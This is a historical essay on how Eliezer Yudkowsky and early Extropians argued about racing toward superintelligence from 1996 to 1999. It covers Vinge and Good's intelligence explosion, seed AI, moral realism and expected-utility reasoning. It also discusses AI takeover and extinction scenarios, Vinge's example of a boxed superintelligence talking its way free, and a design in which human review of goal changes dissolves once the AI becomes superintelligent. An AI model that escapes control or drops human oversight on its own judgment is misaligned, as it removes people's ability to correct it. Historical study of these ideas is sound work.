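# How the Singularity Institute's founders turned from racing toward superintelligence to fearing it, 1996–2003

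## The people, the mailing list and the ideas they started from

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. The organisation is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its leaders expect further AI development to cause human extinction by default. Yudkowsky made most of this shift in seven years. In 1996 he argued that humanity should build superintelligence as fast as possible, because a smarter mind would find out what is right and do it. By 2003 he held that a superintelligence would destroy humanity by default unless its builders had first solved the theory of its goals.

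Yudkowsky was still arguing for speed in the late 1990s, and the first objections came from others. He had his own first doubt in 2000 and broke with his earlier view in 2002 and 2003. People often date this reversal too early, to the late 1990s.

### Vinge's Singularity and the self-improving machine

The institute owed its name to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between person and machine so close that the user counts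 as superhuman, or biology.

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human minds appear and the future becomes unpredictable to us. He reasoned from evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such experiments faster still would outpace humans in the same way, and it could work on designing more intelligent machines. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, he wrote, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress could level off before a smarter-than-human mind appeared.

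The idea of a runaway is older than Vinge's paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

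Yudkowsky's version of the idea was the "seed AI", a program that redesigns itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described the process in *The Extropian Creed*. Programmers need to write only the first version, a simple AI of moderate intelligence that can modify its own code. The program looks for changes that would make it more intelligent and applies them. The new version is better at many things, including finding the next change.

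Whether this process explodes depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose each round of improvement brings the same proportional gain, and the first round takes twelve months. If every later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within two years. If each round instead takes 50 per cent longer than the one before, because the easy improvements went first, the rounds last 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, and the machine keeps improving without an explosion. Good's argument does not establish which series is right. Sceptics in the 1990s could point out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades while chips improved at a roughly steady pace, because the design problems had grown harder too.

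Vinge expected the fast series, and it worried him. He quoted Good's remark that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," he wrote, adding that it might not be the scariest one, given how humans treat animals.

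He also considered the obvious safeguards and rejected them. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed to confine such machines physically or bind them with rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom. He thought that any rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Legal bans would fail for a similar reason, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country forbidding it would just let another get there first. Vinge thought people could choose only the starting conditions, and he admitted that the right choice might not be clear.

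So the danger was part of the idea from the beginning. The essay from which people took Vinge's word "Singularity" named extinction as a possible outcome and dismissed the standard precautions. Early enthusiasts for superintelligence needed a reason to expect a good outcome, and Vinge had offered only fragments of one. He mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called the idea wonderful, but added that most of his friends did not believe it.

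### The Extropians list

Most of the early debate took place on the Extropians email list, which opened in 1991. The list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that graduate students Max More and T. O. Morrow launched in 1988 with a first printing of fifty copies. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Extropianism was a branch of transhumanism. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) describes transhumanists as people who use science, technology and critical thinking to challenge human limits. In practice, that meant life extension, nanotechnology, AI, freezing the dead for later revival, and transferring human minds to computers.

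The Observer (1995) found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Regulars on the list included the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Sasha Chislenko. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reports that thousands of people subscribed over the decade and that most who considered themselves Extropians had never met another. In a poll of early 2002, more than 80 per cent of them were male and more than half were under thirty. A prodigy without a degree could find an audience there because the others had little to judge him by except his writing.

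Goertzel, who knew several of the group's members and wrote as a critic, said they wanted to advance every kind of technology as quickly as possible. Hughes, a sociologist who wanted the movement to shed its libertarianism, observed that list members sometimes discussed catastrophic risks, but that the risks were "generally waved off" as easy to remedy or as worth the reward. Neither man is a neutral witness. But Hans Moravec, a roboticist and one of the movement's heroes, had gone much further in public. When the journalist Mark Dery asked him in 1993 what robots would mean for society, Moravec replied that it hardly mattered what people did, since "they're going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket." Max More preferred to speak of a future superman full of benevolence. Goertzel considered the clash between these two visions the movement's central weakness and also a source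 of its energy.

The group also shared a distrust of government. More and Morrow believed that free markets produce order without anyone in charge, and that the state gets in the way. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* described the group's outlook as "live and let live", so long as nobody starts using force, and warned that enforced equality leads to stagnation. Some had come to these views through experience. Chislenko, for example, had left the Soviet Union illegally and regarded government as almost entirely evil. In the 2002 poll, 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, even though, by Hughes's account, other political views had been gaining ground for a decade. Few in the group would have supported a law to slow AI research. For anyone who also accepted Vinge's view that bans only change who builds superintelligence first, the remaining questions were who should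 build it first and how soon.

### Yudkowsky, the Atkinses and Bostrom

Yudkowsky (1999), in *PS*, a mailing-list post about his age, gave his date of birth as 11 September 1979, so he was barely seventeen when he first argued for reaching superintelligence quickly. He taught himself what he knew and never attended college, as Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes. Goertzel relates that after the seventh grade Yudkowsky had a lasting lack of energy, that his parents' various remedies failed, and that he recovered only when they let him run his own life. Yudkowsky concluded from this that well-meaning people who do not understand you can do you a lot of harm, and that governments do the same to their citizens. He signed the 1999 post with, among other slogans, "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".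 He also wrote in it that his father had not read his web pages and had always taken them for youthful folly.

Moravec worked on robots and More cared most about living longer, while Yudkowsky devoted himself entirely to building a mind smarter than ours. He reasoned that such a mind would solve our other problems for us. He has since disowned his writing from this period, telling readers on his personal website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

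Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded the institute with Yudkowsky and supplied its first funding. They play a much smaller part in the history of its ideas, because Yudkowsky wrote the posts and design documents that record the change of mind.

Nick Bostrom came to the same debates from academia. According to his *CV*, he was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics between 1996 and 2000, and his earlier studies included physics, mathematical logic, artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience. He wrote on the Extropians list but did not share all of its politics. In the late 1990s he helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people who did not want to abolish the state. He agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously, but they disagreed about what such a mind would want.

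### Would a smarter mind be a better one?

That disagreement depends on two ideas from moral philosophy. Moral realism is the view that moral questions have true answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. On this view "slavery is wrong", like "the Earth is round", was true even when most people denied it. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who truly sees that an act is right is thereby moved to do it, without needing a separate desire to be good.

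Moral realism and internalism are easy to confuse, but an everyday case shows the difference. A man finds a wallet containing three hundred dollars and the owner's address. He sincerely agrees that it would be wrong to keep the money, but he keeps it anyway. A moral realist can say that there is a fact about what the man ought to do, and that he knows this fact and acts against it. An internalist has to explain how he could judge that keeping the money is wrong and still keep it. He may not truly see that it is wrong, and may only be repeating what he has heard others say. Or he may see it and feel some desire to return the money, but want to keep it more. An externalist, who rejects internalism, accepts the case as described and says that the man knows what is right but doesn't care about it.

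Now put a superintelligence in his place. The hope that greater intelligence brings better morality rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Moral questions have true answers (moral realism).
2. A more intelligent mind is better at finding them.
3. A mind that finds them is moved to act on them (motivational internalism).

The argument needs both realism and internalism. Without realism, there are no correct moral answers for the machine to discover, so it may reason brilliantly about how to get what it wants, but reasoning can't correct the wants themselves. Even if its moral judgements always moved it to act, those judgements might be anything at all. Without internalism, the machine would find the correct answers but could ignore them, as the man with the wallet did.

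Even with all its premises granted, the argument has a gap, because internalism may imply only some motivation to act rightly, and a stronger goal can still override that, as the wish for money did. The early optimists had a fair reply, which was that evolution gave humans their appetites, and a mind designed from scratch need not have any. Vinge had also remarked that a creature built from scratch might prove more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

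Yudkowsky's moral realism, the premise that made superintelligence look safe to him, did not come from the people around him. Goertzel reports that the Extropians regarded morals as products of biology and culture, with no absolute standing. He was generalising about a quarrelsome group, but if he is roughly right, many of Yudkowsky's fellow enthusiasts would have rejected the premise.

### Expected utility

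One more tool comes up on every side of the debate. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each u is the value of that outcome. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

A hypothetical patient can count on 15 more years of life if she refuses an operation. The operation offers a 90 per cent chance of 20 years and a 10 per cent chance of immediate death. If each year counts as one unit of value, the operation has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, so she should have it. With a success rate of 70 per cent, the expected value falls to 14 and she should refuse. But if success would bring 2,000 years of life, a success rate of 1 per cent is enough to justify the operation, since 0.01 × 2,000 = 20.

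A small chance of a large enough prize outweighs almost everything else, and the people on the Extropians list talked about very large prizes, such as an end to death and minds that spread across the stars. By the same arithmetic, a small chance of extinction matters as much as a small chance of paradise if the stakes are as high, so a person who changes his estimate of one of these probabilities may have to reverse his whole plan.

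In November 1996 Yudkowsky argued for building superintelligence as fast as possible. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 to act on that argument, the same year he first had doubts. In late 2002 he began to see the old plan as fatal.

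## 1996–1999: The argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible

Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages in *Sites*, a post to the Extropians list dated 18 November, describing them as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". One was a practical guide to raising human intelligence, and the other was an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. He wrote the essay to emphasize how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human being would be to us, and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. It also contained what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

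Yudkowsky had found his vocation a few months earlier. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading in it that human history would reach a place "where extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

In *Re: Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity*, a list post of January 1999, he defined the Interim Meaning of Life as what you do if you don't know the External one, which he said might turn out to be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". He reasoned that humans had argued about the purpose of life for thousands of years without settling it, but a superintelligence might settle it, so people should build one in the meantime.

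Some readers objected straight away. In December 1996 a correspondent complained to Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, that he treated important open questions as closed. A list member called Twirlip suspected that intelligence might level off somewhere, and Yudkowsky replied by quoting his essay's definition of smartness as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. This definition covers how well a mind understands things but not what it will want to do with that understanding.

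### Why he expected a smarter mind to be a better one

Twelve years later, in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traced his confidence to arguments at home. His parents told him that experience and maturity counted for more than intelligence. When he questioned Judaism as a boy, they answered that logic has limits and that he would understand when he was older. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He believed intelligence had shaped everything about him, including his conscience, since he had worked out his code of ethics by thinking. So when somebody remarked that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took it for denial. He thought a chimpanzee could never understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He concluded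 that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality".

Yudkowsky's argument required intelligence to be enough for goodness, but his chimpanzee example shows at most that intelligence is necessary. It shows that understanding cooperation takes some intelligence. A confidence trickster has that understanding and uses it to find people who will trust him.

Yudkowsky did not want to fall back on human wishes instead, because he distrusted them. He told Paul Hughes, a list member who put his own survival first, that the human goal system was left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's goals rather than ours (Yudkowsky, 1998). Making survival your first priority, he argued, meant embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". He suspected that goals have real counterparts in the world, much as the things we see usually correspond to physical objects, and that choosing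 the wrong goal was like hallucinating.

In *Re: The Meaning of Life*, a post from February 1997, Yudkowsky sketched a few goals in code. Each goal has a numerical value and a list of the further goals that justify it. Reproduction is worth 400 and embarrassment −300. Dressing properly serves reproduction with a weight of 0.32 and bears on embarrassment with a weight of −0.74, so its value is 0.32 × 400 + (−0.74) × (−300) = 128 + 222 = 350. It bothered him that the program contains a reason to dress properly but no reason why reproduction is worth 400, since reproduction's list of justifications is empty and somebody just typed the number in.

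Yudkowsky thought that evolution had given humans arbitrary goals. He tried to act on a goal's justification and ignore how much he wanted it, and he called intrinsic value "the only logical basis for a goal system". But a chain of justifications has to end somewhere, so he still needed a final goal that was not itself arbitrary.

### A purpose derived from ignorance

In *Re: Boredom*, from early 1997, Yudkowsky put the chance of engineering an objective, self-justifying goal at 20 to 70 per cent, depending on how optimistic he felt that day. He expected it to require explaining why anything exists and why there is conscious experience, two notoriously hard problems. He argued that the odds did not matter much, because if life proved meaningless, nobody would have lost anything by carrying on in the meantime. He compared this with signing up to be frozen after death, which can make sense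 on a 10 per cent chance of revival.

The full argument appeared in December 1998, in a thread headed "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". Yudkowsky had boasted to Hughes that he derived his ultimate goal by "a tight logic chain of minimal length", and defied anyone to find a shorter one that did not assume its own conclusion. Alejandro Dubrovsky, another list member, asked to see it. On 3 December Yudkowsky (1998) posted three steps, which come to this:

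1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either every goal has zero value, or at least one goal has some value. If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision. You can therefore act as if at least one goal has value, although you do not know which.
3. Superintelligence is the best way to find out which goals have value, and a superintelligence will try to find the correct values and act on them. So superintelligence is worth pursuing.

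He added a version in everyday language, in which he expected a superintelligence to act rightly, or at least could not think of "anything else for a superintelligence to do".

Two assumptions went with the steps. LA1, for "logical assumption", is a strong form of moral realism in which moral questions have the same answers for every observer. Yudkowsky expected the answers to be "as strange and alien as quantum physics or general relativity". RA1, for "rational assumption", reads, "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

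Step 3 depends on LA1 and RA1, although Yudkowsky presented them as ground rules for debating morality, separate from the argument. If there are no correct values, a superintelligence can't find them. If people already know the correct values, they don't have to ask it. Yudkowsky soon conceded the second point to Nick Bostrom, who thought RA1 was false. He wrote that "my logic goes out the window" if a radio message from space turned up containing the meaning of life.

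Yudkowsky also did not claim to know that LA1 was true. When Hal Finney asked whether objective morality really existed, he replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know", and that he had no better grounds for believing in objective reality. He defended LA1 with a kind of wager, treating moral realism as the only possibility worth planning for. If LA1 was false, nothing could make his behaviour wrong, so he was free to do what he wanted, which was to behave as if it was true.

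Yudkowsky put much less effort into defending motivational internalism, the claim that a superintelligence would act on the correct values, which makes up half of step 3. He introduced it as a statement about the physical world, "very probable" but too complex to justify in a post. He was nonetheless confident in the conclusion. On 4 December he put the chance of a Singularity at 30 to 80 per cent. Supposing that meaning and reality exist, he was 98 per cent sure that the Singularity was a good thing, but only 40 per cent sure that human awareness was.

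### The argument as a sum

In 2008 Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the same reasoning in terms of expected utility. Let p be the probability that life has meaning. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of 0. Then:

EU(build) = p × U(build) + (1 − p) × 0

EU(wait) = p × U(wait) + (1 − p) × 0

EU(build) − EU(wait) = p × [U(build) − U(wait)]

Both utilities on the right of the last line assume that life has meaning. As long as p is above zero, it affects the size of the difference but not its sign. If building is worth 100 and waiting is worth 60, the difference in favour of building is 39.6 for someone who is 99 per cent sure that life has meaning and 0.4 for someone who is 1 per cent sure, so both should build.

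This argument appealed to a teenager who prided himself on logic, probably because it turns complete ignorance about the purpose of life into a plan, and pessimism about meaning doesn't undermine it. It also seemed to answer the fear of extinction. In the 2008 version, people who warn that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean either that this would be right, in which case we have no business objecting, or that nothing is right, in which case their warning carries no weight. This reply leaves out the possibility that killing everyone would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway.

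Yudkowsky cautioned that he did not trust his memory of the argument and could not bear to reread his old writings, but they support his account on this point. In December 1998 he told Hughes that he would default to a superintelligence's opinions even if he knew that this would result in our death. He added that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone himself, and that such decisions should be left to minds with a better record than ours.

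### The reason for hurry

The argument so far gives no reason to hurry, since a superintelligence that discovered the meaning of life in the year 2500 would still achieve the goal. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he did not morally care when the Singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so.

He was in a hurry because he thought humanity might not last. He told Hughes that as technology advances, it takes fewer resources either to bring about a Singularity or to destroy the world. With mature nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, one person could do either. He did not believe an agreement to go slowly would hold, because good and bad people alike would have excellent motives to cheat. Even if a small group seized all the advanced technology to impose a delay, it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. He also thought that slowing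 technology down would not remove any of the dangers ahead, and would give people more time to blow up the world with the weapons they already had.

The case for speed depends on how much waiting would improve the chance of a good result. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself every year until a superintelligence exists. The chance of surviving a twenty-year wait is then 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. If waiting does not improve the chance of a good result, it reduces the expected value of the Singularity by about 18 per cent. But if the builders use the twenty years to raise that chance from 50 per cent to 70, their overall chance of success is 0.82 × 0.70, or about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they build at once.

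Yudkowsky saw no use for extra time before building a superintelligence, because he expected it to find the right goals by itself and doubted that anything people did beforehand could determine how it would turn out. "What matters is that the intelligence exist," he told Hughes. Once it existed, he had "handed over the responsibility". His case for haste, like his case for building superintelligence at all, therefore depended on a link between intelligence and goodness.

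### The case that does not cancel

Dubrovsky (1998) replied that morality might have several answers, depending on the observer. LA1 would then be false, but people could still be in the wrong, so Yudkowsky would not be free to do as he liked. "True," Yudkowsky answered, adding that perhaps he should have written "opinion-independent". But he saw no scenario of that kind that was both as plausible as objective morality and added "a large anti-Singularity factor" to the sum.

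Yudkowsky had made an important concession by accepting that a third possibility belonged in the calculation. He was now relying on an estimate that its probability was small. Here is the calculation with that possibility included, using figures invented for illustration.

| Supposition | Probability | Utility of building | Utility of waiting | Probability × (build − wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
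| Meaning binds every mind | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | +20 |
| No meaning | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human values are real for us but do not bind a machine | 0.2 | −1000 | 50 | −210 |

The difference is +20 without the bottom row, so people should build, but including that row makes it 20 − 210 = −190, so they should wait. Even a small probability for the bottom row is enough to change the decision. With the top row's probability held at 0.5, waiting is better when the bottom row's probability times 1050 exceeds 20, which happens at about 2 per cent.

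The −1000 stands for extinction, which Yudkowsky himself listed as a possible outcome. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) asked whether superintelligences would need atoms for anything, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He had found excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and the arguments changed every month. He also admitted that he had once said superintelligences would be ethical without realising that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". So although he promised that a superintelligence would be right, he never promised that it would be kind to people.

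In the same document he considered the possibility that superintelligences would end up with essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had programmed into them, and rated it "very slightly plausible". Given the figures in the table, even a very slight chance of this may matter.

The threshold depends on the figures chosen. If building in the bottom row were worth −100 instead of −1000, waiting would be better only when q passed about 13 per cent. It isn't obvious how to choose the figures, because the rows describe different moral worlds and there is no fixed way to convert a unit of value in one into a unit in another. The original argument avoided this difficulty because only one row counted, so the units didn't affect the sign of the result. Once another row counts, the result depends on estimates of how likely extinction is and how bad it would be, so the argument is no longer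 a proof that holds regardless of the degree of doubt.

Dubrovsky also asked why Yudkowsky assumed that the unknown value was positive, since life might have a meaning that it would be bad to discover. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could know whether life was good or bad, but that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on it. This answers the worry about what the superintelligence might learn, provided that it does act on what it learns, but not the worry that the search itself might do harm, which Bostrom raised again in February 1999.

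In 2008, Yudkowsky named two mistakes that explain how he missed the bottom row. He had thought of utility "as a sort of stuff", an amount of inherent value that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless world contained zero. But the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, and adding 100 to every utility doesn't change any choice. A case can be left out of the decision only when all its outcomes are equally good, whether each is worth 0 or 100. A person in a universe with no cosmic purpose can still prefer being alive to being spare parts, so her outcomes are not equally good and her case still affects the decision.

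His other mistake was to assume that by "right" people mean a logic that compels every mind, so that values that were real for humans would bind the machine too. Together, the two mistakes led him to rule out the case in the bottom row. He counted human values without cosmic authority as no meaning at all, and he assumed that every mind would obey them if they were real.

### *Coding a Transhuman AI*

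Yudkowsky had meanwhile turned the argument into a design for a self-improving AI. On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a "fairly massive tome" that was about half finished. Its alternative titles included "Applied Theology 101". He began it as a reply to Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superhuman AI, but realised that his answer needed a page of its own. Most of the document describes architecture, but two sections, "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", discuss the AI's goals.

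The interim goal system is the argument of December 1998 with an AI in the place of a person. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, went through it as the start-up reasoning of a machine with a blank slate:

1. The AI considers two propositions: P, that some goal has a value other than zero, and not-P, that every goal has zero value. It gives P an unknown probability.
2. It compares its options under each. Under not-P all options are equal, so not-P cancels out.
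3. The AI can now act as if there is a goal, G, with unknown content and some value other than zero. Yudkowsky stressed that it acts as if P is true and does not assume it.
4. The AI's ordinary knowledge attaches means to G. If it has a rule of thumb that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, then thinking about G becomes worth doing.

Becoming more intelligent is then also worthwhile, because a more intelligent mind is better able to find out what G is. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky named his own outlook "Externalism" and called it "the Interim Goal System for humans". (This is unrelated to the externalism that denies motivational internalism.) He was proposing to build a machine that reasoned about the purpose of life the same way he did.

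Yudkowsky expected the machine to act on interim goals until, at some unknown point, it discovered the real ones, which he called External goals. His best guess was that these involved the felt quality of pleasure, though he said he did not have the vaguest idea. If the machine became certain that all goals have zero value, its goal system would collapse and it would stop acting. He gave this a moderate probability but did not worry about it, because if nothing has value, no action is better than any other, and so the possibility gave him no reason to choose differently.

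In September 1998, Rob Harris, another list member, remarked that an AI will do nothing spontaneously unless its programmers make it want something. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that a properly designed AI with no goals would not even think. He argued that it needed at least one goal from the start to work out what it should want, because otherwise it "won't have the will to reason it out". But this had to be a justified goal, open to reconsideration, that the AI could have come up with by itself.

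That fills the gap by having the programmer write in the conclusion the AI was supposed to reach. By February 1999, though, Yudkowsky was again claiming to derive goals "without any initial goals whatsoever", and in September 2000 he still remembered this as the point of the design. A commenter on *Real meaning of life has been found*, a much later web post whose author had adopted the old view, repeated the objection: "If it has no goals, why is it even carrying out that calculation?" Even the blank slate needs somebody to install a procedure that weighs options by value and picks the best one.

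### "No Asimov Laws"

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have built-in laws that require them to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky called any such imposed rule a "coercion" and thought coercions were the main danger in building an AI. The first version of his Prime Directive was an instruction to programmers: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI."

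In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky made an engineering argument about which of a self-improving AI's goals would survive repeated redesign. He reasoned that if a goal had reasons behind it, the AI could work it out again after each redesign, because the AI would still know those reasons. A goal that someone had typed in would have no such support, so if it faded at any stage, it would not come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, for any self-improving AI humans could design, there was a point beyond which the reasoned goals were certain to prevail over the typed-in ones. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," he wrote, and he counted moral questions as questions of truth.

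The list argued about the directive for most of a week. Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer and critic, called it "really silly" and said that nobody had ever taken Asimov's laws seriously, least of all Asimov. In *Re: AI Prime Directive*, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Asimov's report that people in AI sometimes told him the laws would be a good guide. Yudkowsky also worried about the venture capitalists, marketers and managers who had learned from Asimov that AIs need coercions to keep them in order. Broderick recommended John Sladek's comic novels about robots that escape their restraints. Yudkowsky had read them and complained that they would make readers want more restraints, which he thought drove robots insane.

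Broderick then asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. As an example, he said that walking towards the horizon once seemed illogical, because you would fall off the edge of the world. Yudkowsky answered that he had never said the directive was easy or even achievable, only that programmers should try. He restated it more bluntly, beginning with "No damn coercions and no damn lies". He told programmers to check all the reasoning about goals three times, make sure the AI knew it was fallible, and then let it "make up its own bloody mind".

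Broderick had the stronger argument. The directive requires a programmer to keep out goals that lack a true justification, but according to RA1, no programmer knows what the true justifications are. Yudkowsky more or less replied that this ignorance is a reason to leave the goals to the AI. But that is safe only if the AI will find good goals, and Broderick had given him no reason to be more confident that it would.

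Michael Lorrey suggested a compromise with a single rule, that the AI should always choose what most benefits its own rational long-term self-interest. If libertarian theory was right, he thought, an AI that followed this rule would do others the least harm. Yudkowsky replied that this was "exactly wrong" and that Lorrey was just slapping his "own moral prejudices on the AI". He considered any rule a coercion if the AI could not think of it unaided, by pure logic. He wrote that there should be "no basic rules at all", whether to serve humans, itself or even the truth. Without them, the AI would have to guess, as an honest human does.

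Lorrey protested that the AI must have at least one primary goal. Yudkowsky told him that the programmer did not have to force one on it. He said he was speaking as a computer programmer, not a moral philosopher, and that Lorrey's altruistic motives were exactly what he was afraid of.

In *Comparative AI disasters* (February 1999), Yudkowsky compared two imaginary machines. One starts with the bare goal of maximising joy, and the other with an interim goal system. They behave alike until they redesign the part of themselves that handles goals. The joy machine may then discard its goal as a leftover from a bad design, and nobody can tell what it will do next. The other machine can rebuild its goals from what it knows. Yudkowsky added that he had realised that day that an advanced AI might have no separate goal system, and that he had been "flat wrong" to expect one. He took this as support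 for the directive, because goals that an AI understands should survive even a surprise of that size.

Yudkowsky was early in asking whether an AI's goals would survive self-improvement, which is a serious engineering question. In his answer, however, the AI judges its goals by a standard outside them. An AI whose only goal is to produce joy doesn't need to know why joy is good to have a reason to keep that goal when it redesigns itself. It has a reason already, because a version without the goal would produce less joy.

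### Fabulich's objection and the 1999 revision

Yudkowsky had written that people use their old system of values to choose a new one, and that he wanted to jump out of the system and find the real answer. In December 1998, Dan Fabulich, who wrote from a Yale address, asked why a superintelligence should be able to do that: "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent" (Fabulich 1998). Two days later he added that a rule for breaking rules is itself a rule. A superintelligence would have to evaluate any new morality from inside its existing outlook, which might steer it away from the correct one. He expected it to follow its own interests, in the broad sense that Mother Teresa also followed hers. He also denied that life without objective morality would be meaningless, since plenty of people find meaning without it.

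In March 1999 Fabulich turned this into an attack on the design. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999), he argued that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" do not exhaust the possibilities, because a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. Strictly speaking, a goal has either some value or none, but the two propositions cover every possibility only if "value" means value to everyone, and Fabulich was asking what happens if it does not.

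In that case, he wrote, the possibility does not drop out of the equation. If a superintelligence breaks him down for spare parts, it may give this result a positive value while he gives it a negative one, and both may be correct. He should then oppose building the machine, even though it reasons perfectly and makes no moral mistake. He described the case in the bottom row of the table more than nine years before Yudkowsky gave his own account of what had gone wrong.

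Yudkowsky replied the same morning that the published section on interim goal systems was out of date. He had "decoupled" the interim goal system from objective morality, and he said it did not rely on any assumption about whether values depend on the observer. The AI would assume only that one of its options is "most correct", and "you may add 'to the AI' if you wish". The Prime Directive now read "Maintain choices as the holistic function of reasoning", which meant that goals should be spread through everything the AI knows, so that they can reassemble themselves when its architecture changes.

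The revised design repairs the AI's reasoning but does not answer Fabulich's question of why a human being should want such an AI built. The old answer was that whatever the AI discovered would be right for everyone. If its choices are only the most correct ones to the AI, Fabulich can reply that they may be wrong for him, and the revised design gives him no reason to think otherwise.

Yudkowsky did plan some precautions. On 25 March he quoted to Lorrey from an unpublished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In it, the programmers tell the AI that it is fallible and that a human must review any change to its goals, since a small error there could grow. They ask it to keep these precautions "forever, or as long as you can". He conceded that this came "perilously close" to an absolute command. But he intended the AI to accept the precautions because it was fallible, and once it became superintelligent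 that reason would be "obviously false" and the precautions would dissolve.

Yudkowsky took the same view of himself. He wrote that he would not use humanity for spare atoms under any conditions, but he thought a superintelligent version of himself might decide differently. In July 1999 another list member mentioned a flatmate who strongly believed in Asimov's three laws. Yudkowsky referred him to the sections on interim goal systems and the Prime Directive for the reasons such laws were "a really, really bad idea".

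## 1998–1999: Nick Bostrom's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Bostrom answered the three-step argument on 4 December 1998, the day after Yudkowsky posted it. Bostrom found it interesting but unsound, because he thought RA1 was false. He wrote that people may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but that doesn't mean they know nothing about them. He said that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could list many more such statements.

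One of these truths might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive into the world after the Singularity. If so, anyone deciding how soon to build a superintelligence must also weigh their survival. Bostrom imagined a case in which postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically raise everyone's chance of living through it, and was "pretty sure" that waiting would be right.

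Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 90 per cent that torturing people for fun was "not right", but he would not say that he knew it was wrong. He wrote that intensity of experience might be the ultimate good, or that the torturer's joy might count and the victim's pain might not. He would still "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". When Bostrom said that his objection worked as well with probabilities as with certainties, Yudkowsky concluded that they basically agreed.

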